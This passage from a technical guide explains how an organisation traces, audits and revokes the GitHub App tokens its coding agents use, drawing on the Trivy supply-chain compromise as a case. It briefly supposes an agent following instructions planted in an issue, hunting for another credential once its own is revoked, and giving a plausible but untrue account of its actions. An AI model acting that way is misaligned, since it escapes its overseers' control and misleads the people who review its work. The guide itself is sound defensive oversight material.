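  "issued_at": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z",
  "hashed_token": "q7Xv...",
  "task": "task-381",
  "requester": "developer@example.org",
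  "agent": "library-agent",
  "repositories": ["shared-library", "accounts", "billing",
                   "orders", "search", "shipping"]
}
```

The broker should log each token's hash with the task the token is for, so that an investigator can match the hash to GitHub's `hashed_token` field and identify the task. The broker needs a new entry for each renewal and each sub-agent because every new token has a different hash. It should keep the log where no agent can write to it.

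GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* gives this command for computing the hash on macOS or Linux:

```
echo -n TOKEN | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary | base64
```

Without `-n`, the command hashes an extra line break and produces a different value. A broker should compute the hash inside its own program so that the token doesn't end up in a command history.

Two differences in format can also prevent a match. GitHub's script for Windows PowerShell prints the hash in hexadecimal, while the example in the same guide is in base64. The command above prints 44 characters, including a trailing equals sign, but GitHub's example has only 43. A program that compares hashes should convert them to one format and ignore a trailing equals sign.

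The method depends on GitHub recording the hash of an installation token when the agent pushes. GitHub's guide includes Apps among the credentials that have token data in the audit log. But when GitHub first added this data to Git events, *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* listed personal access tokens, OAuth tokens, SSH keys and deploy keys, but not installation tokens. The later guide probably reflects wider coverage. A test push would show whether the hashes match before anyone needs to rely on them.

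If the hash is missing, the investigator can try to identify the task from the repository and the time. That works when only one agent is running. If ten tasks run at once, each with a token that covers six of the 20 approved repositories, an action in `orders` could have come from about three of them. Branch names such as `agent/task-381` narrow the candidates further, provided that the agent couldn't choose the name.

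### Tracing a bad commit in `orders`

The agent pushed its change to `orders`, the fourth of the six repositories, at 09:31 on Monday 7 December. A reviewer merged it on Tuesday. On Friday the team that owns `orders` found that customers could apply the same discount twice, and traced the bug to one commit.

1. The commit's author is `example-agent[bot]`. There is no Verified badge, because the agent pushed with Git, so for now the name is only a lead.
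2. The pull request shows that the change came from the branch `agent/task-381`. It also has the original commit, in case the merge created a copy.
3. An enterprise owner exports the Git events for Monday as a file. GitHub's website doesn't show these events, and GitHub (2023) warned that a search by token hash doesn't return them either, so the investigator searches the file.
4. The file contains a push to `orders` at 09:31. The actor is the App's bot, the credential is an installation token, and its hash begins with `q7Xv`.
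5. The broker's log has the same hash, with the task, the developer who asked for it and the six repositories.
6. The task record contains her instructions. She asked for a new function in the library and updates to five services, and didn't mention discounts.

In step 4, the fields that GitHub lists for a push event include the repository and the time, but not the branch or the commit's ID. If the agent pushed to `orders` twice within a minute, the investigator can't tell from this event which push contained the fault. GitHub can also send the organisation's server a message, called a *webhook*, for each push. This message includes the branch and the commit IDs, but the organisation has to set up the webhook beforehand.

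The investigator can now search the exported file for other pushes with the same hash to find the repositories where the agent used that token. Somebody should read the other five changes before the team closes the case. If the agent renewed its token during the task, the broker's log lists the other hashes to search for.

If a separate program had created the commit through the API, the export wouldn't include the push. The investigator would start with the Verified badge, which shows that GitHub authenticated the App, and then look up the commit's ID in the program's log.

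### The same search under a shared account

Suppose the agent had used `platform-team`, the account whose password eight engineers know. The first two steps are much the same, except that the author could be any name the agent's machine was set to use. The exported file then shows that `platform-team` pushed to `orders` at 09:31 with a classic personal access token.

If the nightly release script shares that token, the time of the push makes it unlikely that the script made it, but an engineer could also have used the token. Some organisations have GitHub record the source IP address, which might point to a particular machine.

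If the agent had its own token and somebody had recorded the token's hash, the investigator could rule out the script. But the agent would have used that token for every task for months, so the hash would identify the agent, not which task it was doing. No entry would connect the push to a requester. The investigator would have to ask eight people, one of whom may have left, what they remember about Monday morning.

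### How long the records last

| Record | Available for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Most audit-log events, including Copilot's | 180 days | Website, API, export or stream |
| Git events, including clones and pushes | 7 days | API, export or stream |
| Individual API requests | As long as the organisation keeps them | Stream only, if an owner has turned them on |
| Copilot sessions in the "view all" list | 24 hours | Website |
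| Copilot session data, where available | 48 hours | API; a stream keeps it for as long as the organisation wants |

The seven-day retention period for Git events is the most serious limit. In the example, the team found the fault on Friday, three days before the record of Monday's push was due to be deleted. Many faults take longer than a week to surface. After a week, the broker's log would still show that task 381 had a token for `orders`, but not whether the agent used it.

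The log keeps other events for 180 days. The website shows only the last three months unless the person searching specifies a date range, according to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. On GitHub Enterprise Server, an administrator has to enable Git events before the log contains any.

The remedy is to stream the log, so that GitHub continually copies new events to storage the organisation controls. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that a stream contains audit and Git events for every organisation in the enterprise, starting when an owner turns it on. A stream turned on after an incident therefore won't contain the events of that incident.

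A stream can also fail without anyone noticing at first. GitHub checks each stream every 24 hours and emails the enterprise owners if something is wrong. They then have six days to fix it before events may be lost. When an owner pauses a stream, GitHub keeps events for seven days. After a pause of three weeks or more, the stream restarts from the present and all events from the pause are lost. Some events arrive twice, so a program that counts an agent's pushes should remove duplicates first.

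Even a stream can miss some of an agent's API requests. An owner can include API requests, which GitHub makes available only through streaming, but the feature covers only endpoints that GitHub considers relevant to security. If the organisation needs to know everything an agent read, a proxy between the agent and GitHub can keep a fuller log.

Only enterprise owners can set up a stream. An organisation without an enterprise account can use webhooks to record pushes and pull requests on its own server. Push webhooks don't include a token hash, so the organisation has to use the branch name or commit ID to match each push to its task.

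### Sessions on developers' machines

GitHub's audit log covers what agents do on GitHub, but most of an agent's work happens elsewhere. GitHub says the log omits the prompts users send to Copilot on their own machines, and that some companies have written hooks to send events from Copilot's command-line program to their own logging service.

Session streaming now fills part of this gap. It sends prompts, responses and tool calls to the organisation's storage, and GitHub says it covers the cloud agent, the command-line program and several code editors. It is still in public preview, and is available only to enterprises that have *managed users*, whose accounts the company creates and controls, or that pay for a version of GitHub that keeps their data in a chosen region. GitHub trims any prompt or response that would make a record larger than 1 MB, and marks the record as truncated.

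The feature covers Copilot, so it doesn't help with an agent the organisation built on another company's model. For that agent, the program that starts each session should save its own log and store the session's ID with the task.

Copilot also has a lighter option, described in GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*. An administrator can have Copilot's programs report the user's Copilot account, computer account and machine name, but no prompts or code. This is enough to establish who was running an agent on which laptop at 09:31.

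### Why the agent did it

The trace from `orders` led to a developer who never mentioned discounts. The log shows which credential pushed the change and who requested the task, but not why the agent altered the discount code. The agent may have misunderstood her, or followed instructions someone planted in an issue. GitHub would have recorded the same events either way, so a manager who treats the requester's name as proof of fault could punish the wrong person.

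If the session log shows that the agent read an issue in `orders` at 09:20 and changed the discount code at 09:24, the investigator knows to read that issue next. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the log, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did.

Such logs are sensitive, though. GitHub warns that they can include source code, file contents, commands and tool results, and recommends collecting only what the organisation needs. A log of the library task would contain parts of all six repositories, so an employee without access to `billing` could read its code in the log. The log might also contain passwords the agent found and messages that developers thought were private.

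An organisation can reasonably keep the broker's entries for years, because they are small and contain little that is private. It could delete full session logs after, say, 60 days, and have a second person approve each request to open one. If a fault is found after the logs are deleted, the investigator can still find out which agent made the change and who asked for it, but will probably never learn what the agent had read.

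## Revoking access

A mistake by an agent and a compromised signing key need different remedies. A developer who sees the library agent rewriting the wrong function needs to stop one task. If GitHub's audit log shows a push by the bot with a token the broker never issued, somebody else has probably used the App's signing key, which is a bigger problem for the organisation.

Revoking a credential does not stop the agent itself. The agent can keep working on its clone, and it may look for another credential when its own stops working. Whoever revokes the credential should also stop the agent's process or disconnect its machine from the network.

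### From one token to the whole enterprise

| Method | Who can use it | What stops | What carries on | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one token | Whoever has the token's value | That token | The App's other tokens, and requests for new ones | Apparently at once |
| Remove a repository from the installation | An organisation owner or the repository's administrator | The App's access to that repository | Access to the other 19 | No time given |
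| Suspend the installation | An organisation owner, or the people who manage the App | The App's access to the organisation | Its installations elsewhere | No time given |
| Delete a signing key | The people who manage the App | Requests for new tokens with that key | The App's other keys, and probably tokens already issued | No time given |
| Uninstall the App | An organisation owner, or whoever holds the signing key | All the App's installation tokens for the organisation | Its installations elsewhere | Possibly after a delay |
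| Use the enterprise-wide credential tools | Enterprise owners, people they delegate to, and organisation owners | Users' tokens and SSH keys | Installation tokens, deploy keys and workflow tokens | Deletion runs in batches |

### Revoking one token

A program revokes an installation token by sending `DELETE /installation/token`. According to GitHub, this revokes only the token that authenticates the request. The broker can identify the task from the hash in its log, but it needs the token itself to revoke access, so it should keep an encrypted copy of each token until the token expires.

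Revoking a token is permanent, but the broker can issue another. A developer who wants to stop the library task should therefore cancel it in the broker's records before revoking its token. Otherwise, the program that runs the agent may obtain a replacement seconds later. If the agent has started sub-agents, the broker has to revoke each of their tokens as well.

In March, GitHub (2026) extended a public service that lets anyone submit an exposed credential to be revoked, even if it isn't theirs. The service accepts five types of credential, but not installation tokens. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes an App's token if somebody pushes it to a public repository.

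### Blocking one repository or the whole installation

If the agent is doing damage only in `billing`, an owner can remove that repository from the installation and let the agent continue in the other five. The settings page is the easiest place to do this. The API accepts the request only if the installation covers selected repositories and the caller uses a classic personal access token, which many organisations have barred.

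Suspending the installation blocks the App throughout the organisation but keeps its settings. An organisation owner can do this on GitHub's website, and the App's owner or managers can do it through the API, separately for each installation. According to GitHub, only the side that suspended the App can lift the suspension.

If the App's signing key has leaked, a thief could presumably undo a suspension made through the API, because the API accepts the App's signed statement both for suspending an installation and for lifting the suspension. The thief couldn't undo a suspension that an owner made in the organisation's settings.

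Uninstalling the App also ends its access, but to restore access the owner has to reinstall it and select the 20 repositories again. GitHub recommends suspending the App to block access temporarily. GitHub's API responds to an uninstall request with HTTP status 202, which means the server has accepted the request but may not have finished it.

Revoking access takes extra steps when an App acts on behalf of users. GitHub notes that suspension leaves members' authorisations in place, so the App can presumably use them again once the suspension ends. Deleting the signing key also doesn't replace the *client secret*, which the App uses to obtain user tokens.

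### Whether tokens already issued keep working

GitHub states that uninstalling an App deactivates its installation tokens. It also states that a suspended App "cannot access resources" in the organisation, so tokens that agents already hold should stop working. But in the API manual, GitHub mentions only blocked API requests and webhooks, not Git operations. GitHub also doesn't document whether an unexpired token works again after somebody lifts the suspension.

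GitHub explains how to delete an App's signing key but not what happens to the tokens a program has already obtained with it. The key signs the request for a token, not the token itself, so there is no obvious reason why deleting the key would invalidate existing tokens. An organisation should assume that they work until they expire.

Revocation probably works for both the old token format and the new stateless one, though GitHub hasn't documented how. The API manual still says that nobody can use a revoked token, and it makes no exception for either format. But a server that checks only a stateless token's contents and signature would accept a revoked token until it expired, so the server also has to check a list of revoked tokens or something similar. GitHub's announcement of the new format didn't mention revocation. Its statement that existing tokens would "continue to work until they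 expire" was about old-format tokens during the changeover.

An organisation can avoid relying on undocumented behaviour by keeping the installation suspended for at least an hour after it deletes the last old key. By then, every token obtained with the old keys will have expired.

### The tools for users' credentials

GitHub's *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) announced in February that enterprise owners can count the credentials authorised through single sign-on, temporarily block single sign-on for everyone except enterprise owners, remove credentials' access to organisations protected by single sign-on, or delete users' tokens and SSH keys. Deletion works only for accounts that the enterprise manages. In June, GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026) let enterprise owners act against a single user, and let users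 revoke all their own credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) added revocation by type in August, such as all personal access tokens, and gave organisation owners the same tools.

None of these tools affects installation tokens, so they can't stop an agent that uses a GitHub App. They are useful if the agent has a developer's token or one for the shared `platform-team` account.

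GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* warns that an organisation could need months to recover from revoking everyone's credentials. It also warns that GitHub deletes credentials for members in batches and may delete a replacement that a user creates before the operation finishes. If an organisation instead removes a fine-grained token's access, the token's owner can assign it to the organisation again, although the organisation may require approval.

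### Waiting for the token to expire

Revoking a stolen token can end a thief's access before the token expires. Suppose a thief copies the task's token for the six repositories when the broker issues it at 09:00, and the token expires at 10:00. If an alert arrives at 09:20 and an engineer revokes the token at 09:25, the thief has had 2.5 repository-hours of access instead of 6.

Revoking access at 09:25 would prevent another 35 minutes of harmful pushes and comments, but the thief may already have copied everything. If each clone takes 30 seconds, cloning all six repositories takes three minutes. Revocation wouldn't delete those clones or undo changes already made, so somebody would still have to find and repair the changes.

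Waiting for a token to expire is reasonable when it is left over from a finished task and there is no sign that anyone else has it. Waiting is useless against somebody with the signing key, who can sign new tokens.

### The Trivy compromise

The Trivy attack of early 2026 shows what can happen when an organisation replaces its credentials but an intruder keeps access. Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that many teams run in their automated jobs. Aqua's project used a machine user called aqua-bot, with a personal access token that worked across many of its repositories. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, at least 33 automated workflows used this token.

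In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and stole a privileged token. BoostSecurity dates the theft to 27 February and identifies the token as aqua-bot's. The next day, branches with a name linked to a known attack campaign appeared in Trivy's repository under aqua-bot's account.

The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials, replacing each with a new one, but the attackers kept access. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March the attackers moved version tags in `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows, to point to malicious code. They also used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Workflows that requested an old version now ran code that stole credentials before doing the normal scan, so their users saw nothing unusual.

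Aqua and the security company Mondoo report that the attackers overwrote 76 of 77 version tags. BoostSecurity reports 75 of 76, and a later passage of Aqua's post also mentions 75. They agree that only version 0.35.0 was not overwritten. The maintainers' advisory, republished by GCVE as *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, attributes this to GitHub's immutable releases feature, which the team had turned on two weeks earlier. Aqua also offers another explanation, that this tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their changes.

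To disguise the replacement commits, the attackers copied details from the originals, including the authors' names, dates and messages. But the replacements lacked the signatures that GitHub had added to the originals. Some were also dated 2021 or 2022 but followed a commit from March 2026, so their dates could not be real. Elsewhere, the attackers impersonated a Trivy maintainer and the chief executive of another software company.

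Aqua says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC. However, the timeline in ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) shows aqua-bot adding secret-stealing workflows to three repositories between 21:31 and 21:36. If both times are right, the attackers still had a working credential almost an hour after the attack was reportedly contained, and used it to change three repositories in about five minutes.

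On 22 March, two more malicious versions of Trivy appeared on Docker Hub, a service that distributes packaged software, and later that day the attackers made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua discovered the new activity while bringing in an outside incident-response company, and concluded that the attackers had regained access after the first containment effort. By 24 March, Aqua was revoking and replacing credentials across all its environments.

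According to BoostSecurity, the attackers also used aqua-bot to delete the online discussion of the February theft, which slowed others in connecting the two attacks. A team responding to an incident should keep its notes where the compromised account can't edit them.

### Why gradual replacement can fail

Accounts differ on how the attackers kept their access after 1 March. BoostSecurity, writing during its investigation, thought it most likely that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's token. Aqua says the team did rotate credentials but missed some. The maintainers add in their advisory that they didn't revoke all the old credentials at the same time. They say the attackers may have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets during the changeover, which took a few days. The published evidence doesn't settle which credential the attackers used.

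The danger in a gradual changeover is easy to see with two credentials, A and B, when an intruder has both and B can run jobs that read stored secrets:

| Time | What the team does | What the intruder has |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Revokes A and stores a new A | B |
| 10:05 | Prepares to replace B | B, and the new A, which a job run with B has read |
| 11:00 | Revokes B and stores a new B | The new A |

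By 11:00 the team has replaced credentials A and B, but the intruder still has access. If the new A can also run jobs that can read B, the intruder can soon read the new B.

If the team suspects a theft, it should revoke credentials A and B, and both revocations should take effect before it stores either replacement. They needn't happen at the same time. Everything that depends on A or B stops in the meantime, so teams are tempted to replace the credentials one at a time. That is fine for routine maintenance when nobody suspects a theft.

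Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* points out that a team can test whether an old credential still works, but not whether it has rotated everything. After a theft, the team should try each known old credential and confirm that GitHub rejects it. This won't find credentials that nobody remembers, so the team also needs a list of where each credential came from.

Users of the malicious Trivy versions had to replace their own credentials as well. Some evidently didn't, because tokens stolen in the March attack still worked for the Gheist attackers about six months later.

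### An order of work for the 20 repositories

Suppose the security team finds a push to `orders` whose token hash doesn't appear in the broker's log. It has ruled out a logging fault, so it has to assume that somebody has the signing key. The team should respond in this order:

1. **Suspend the installation** from the organisation's settings, and stop the broker and the running agents. If the App is installed in other organisations, their owners have to suspend it too. The team should keep copies of the machines' disks and logs as evidence.
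2. **Delete the old signing keys.** GitHub won't delete an App's only key, so somebody has to create a new one first. That person should use a clean machine, put the key in a new vault that the old broker can't use, and then delete every other key. If the App acts for users, the client secret needs replacing as well.
3. **Search the logs.** Git events come first, because GitHub keeps them for only seven days. The team lists every push by the bot and marks those whose token hashes the broker never recorded.
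4. **Check what the intruder left behind.** This includes signing keys that nobody recognises, changed workflow files and scripts, new branches and releases, and tags that have moved. If a changed script has run in an automated job, the team should treat that job's secrets as stolen.
5. **Repair the repositories and the original fault.** People revert harmful changes through normal review and restore moved tags from a trusted record.
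6. **Reissue access.** Once an hour has passed since step 2, the team gives the new key to a rebuilt broker, lifts the suspension and starts with one agent in one repository.

The App's limited permissions shorten step 4, because an App that can write only code and pull requests can't, for example, add a deploy key or change branch protection. But someone who used a changed script to steal another secret may have had more access, so the team should also search whatever that secret could reach.

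Tags have to be checked directly against a saved list of their commit IDs. BoostSecurity found that overwritten tags don't appear in GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, so a team that watched only that record would have missed the main change in `trivy-action`. If the 20 repositories have 40 tags each, a script has to compare 800 commit IDs with the list, which takes minutes if the list already exists. The list should be stored where no agent can write to it.

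GitHub recommends a different order for a compromised key: generate a new one, update the App to use it, and then delete the old one. This avoids an interruption and is sensible for a routine change. It is wrong when an intruder may still be inside the broker or able to read its secrets, because updating the App would give the intruder the new key, and the old key would keep working during the update. The procedure described earlier also creates a new key early, but nobody uses it until the team has closed the old routes and rebuilt the broker.

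The whole organisation loses its coding agents for at least an hour, and probably much longer. This is usually tolerable because people can still push their own changes, but it would be excessive if an agent were merely rewriting the wrong function. In that case, it is enough to cancel the task, revoke the agent's token and stop the process.

### A revocation drill

A drill shows how GitHub behaves where its documentation is vague, and whether staff can act quickly. The organisation can register a test App set up like the real one and install it on two empty repositories. A script uses one of the App's tokens to read a file through the API every five seconds and to push an empty commit with Git every ten seconds. It records the time and result of each attempt. The reads use 720 API requests an hour, well within the limit of 5,000.

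With the script running, somebody tries each method on a fresh token:

| Action | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Revoke the token | Whether both the API requests and the pushes fail |
| Remove one repository | Whether the token still works in the other |
| Suspend the installation, then lift the suspension within the hour | Whether pushes fail, and whether the old token works again |
| Delete the signing key | Whether the old token survives, and whether GitHub still accepts a statement signed before the deletion |
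| Uninstall the App | How long the token works after the request |

The time between the last success and the first failure shows how quickly each method works, to within five or ten seconds. The team should run the tests with both token formats if it can, but GitHub has said it will later stop accepting its temporary header for choosing a format. The team can tell which format it received by counting the dots after `ghs_`, since a new token has two and an old one has none.

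The drill should also time the people involved:

- from the alert until somebody with the authority to suspend the App responds
- from that response until the script's first failure
- from the failure until the team has listed every repository the token touched
- from the list until an agent is working again with a new credential

Suppose these take 25 minutes, 2 minutes, 3 hours and 5 hours. A faster revocation script would shorten an intruder's access by at most two minutes, while a second owner on call might shorten it by 20. The three-hour search suggests that the exported logs are hard to use, which the team can fix before a real incident.

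A test App can't reveal everything that depends on the real one. Once a year, at a quiet time, the organisation can suspend the real installation for ten minutes and see which jobs fail. If a release script uses the agents' App, the team can give that script its own App. The team can then suspend the agents' App to stop an intruder without also stopping the release.
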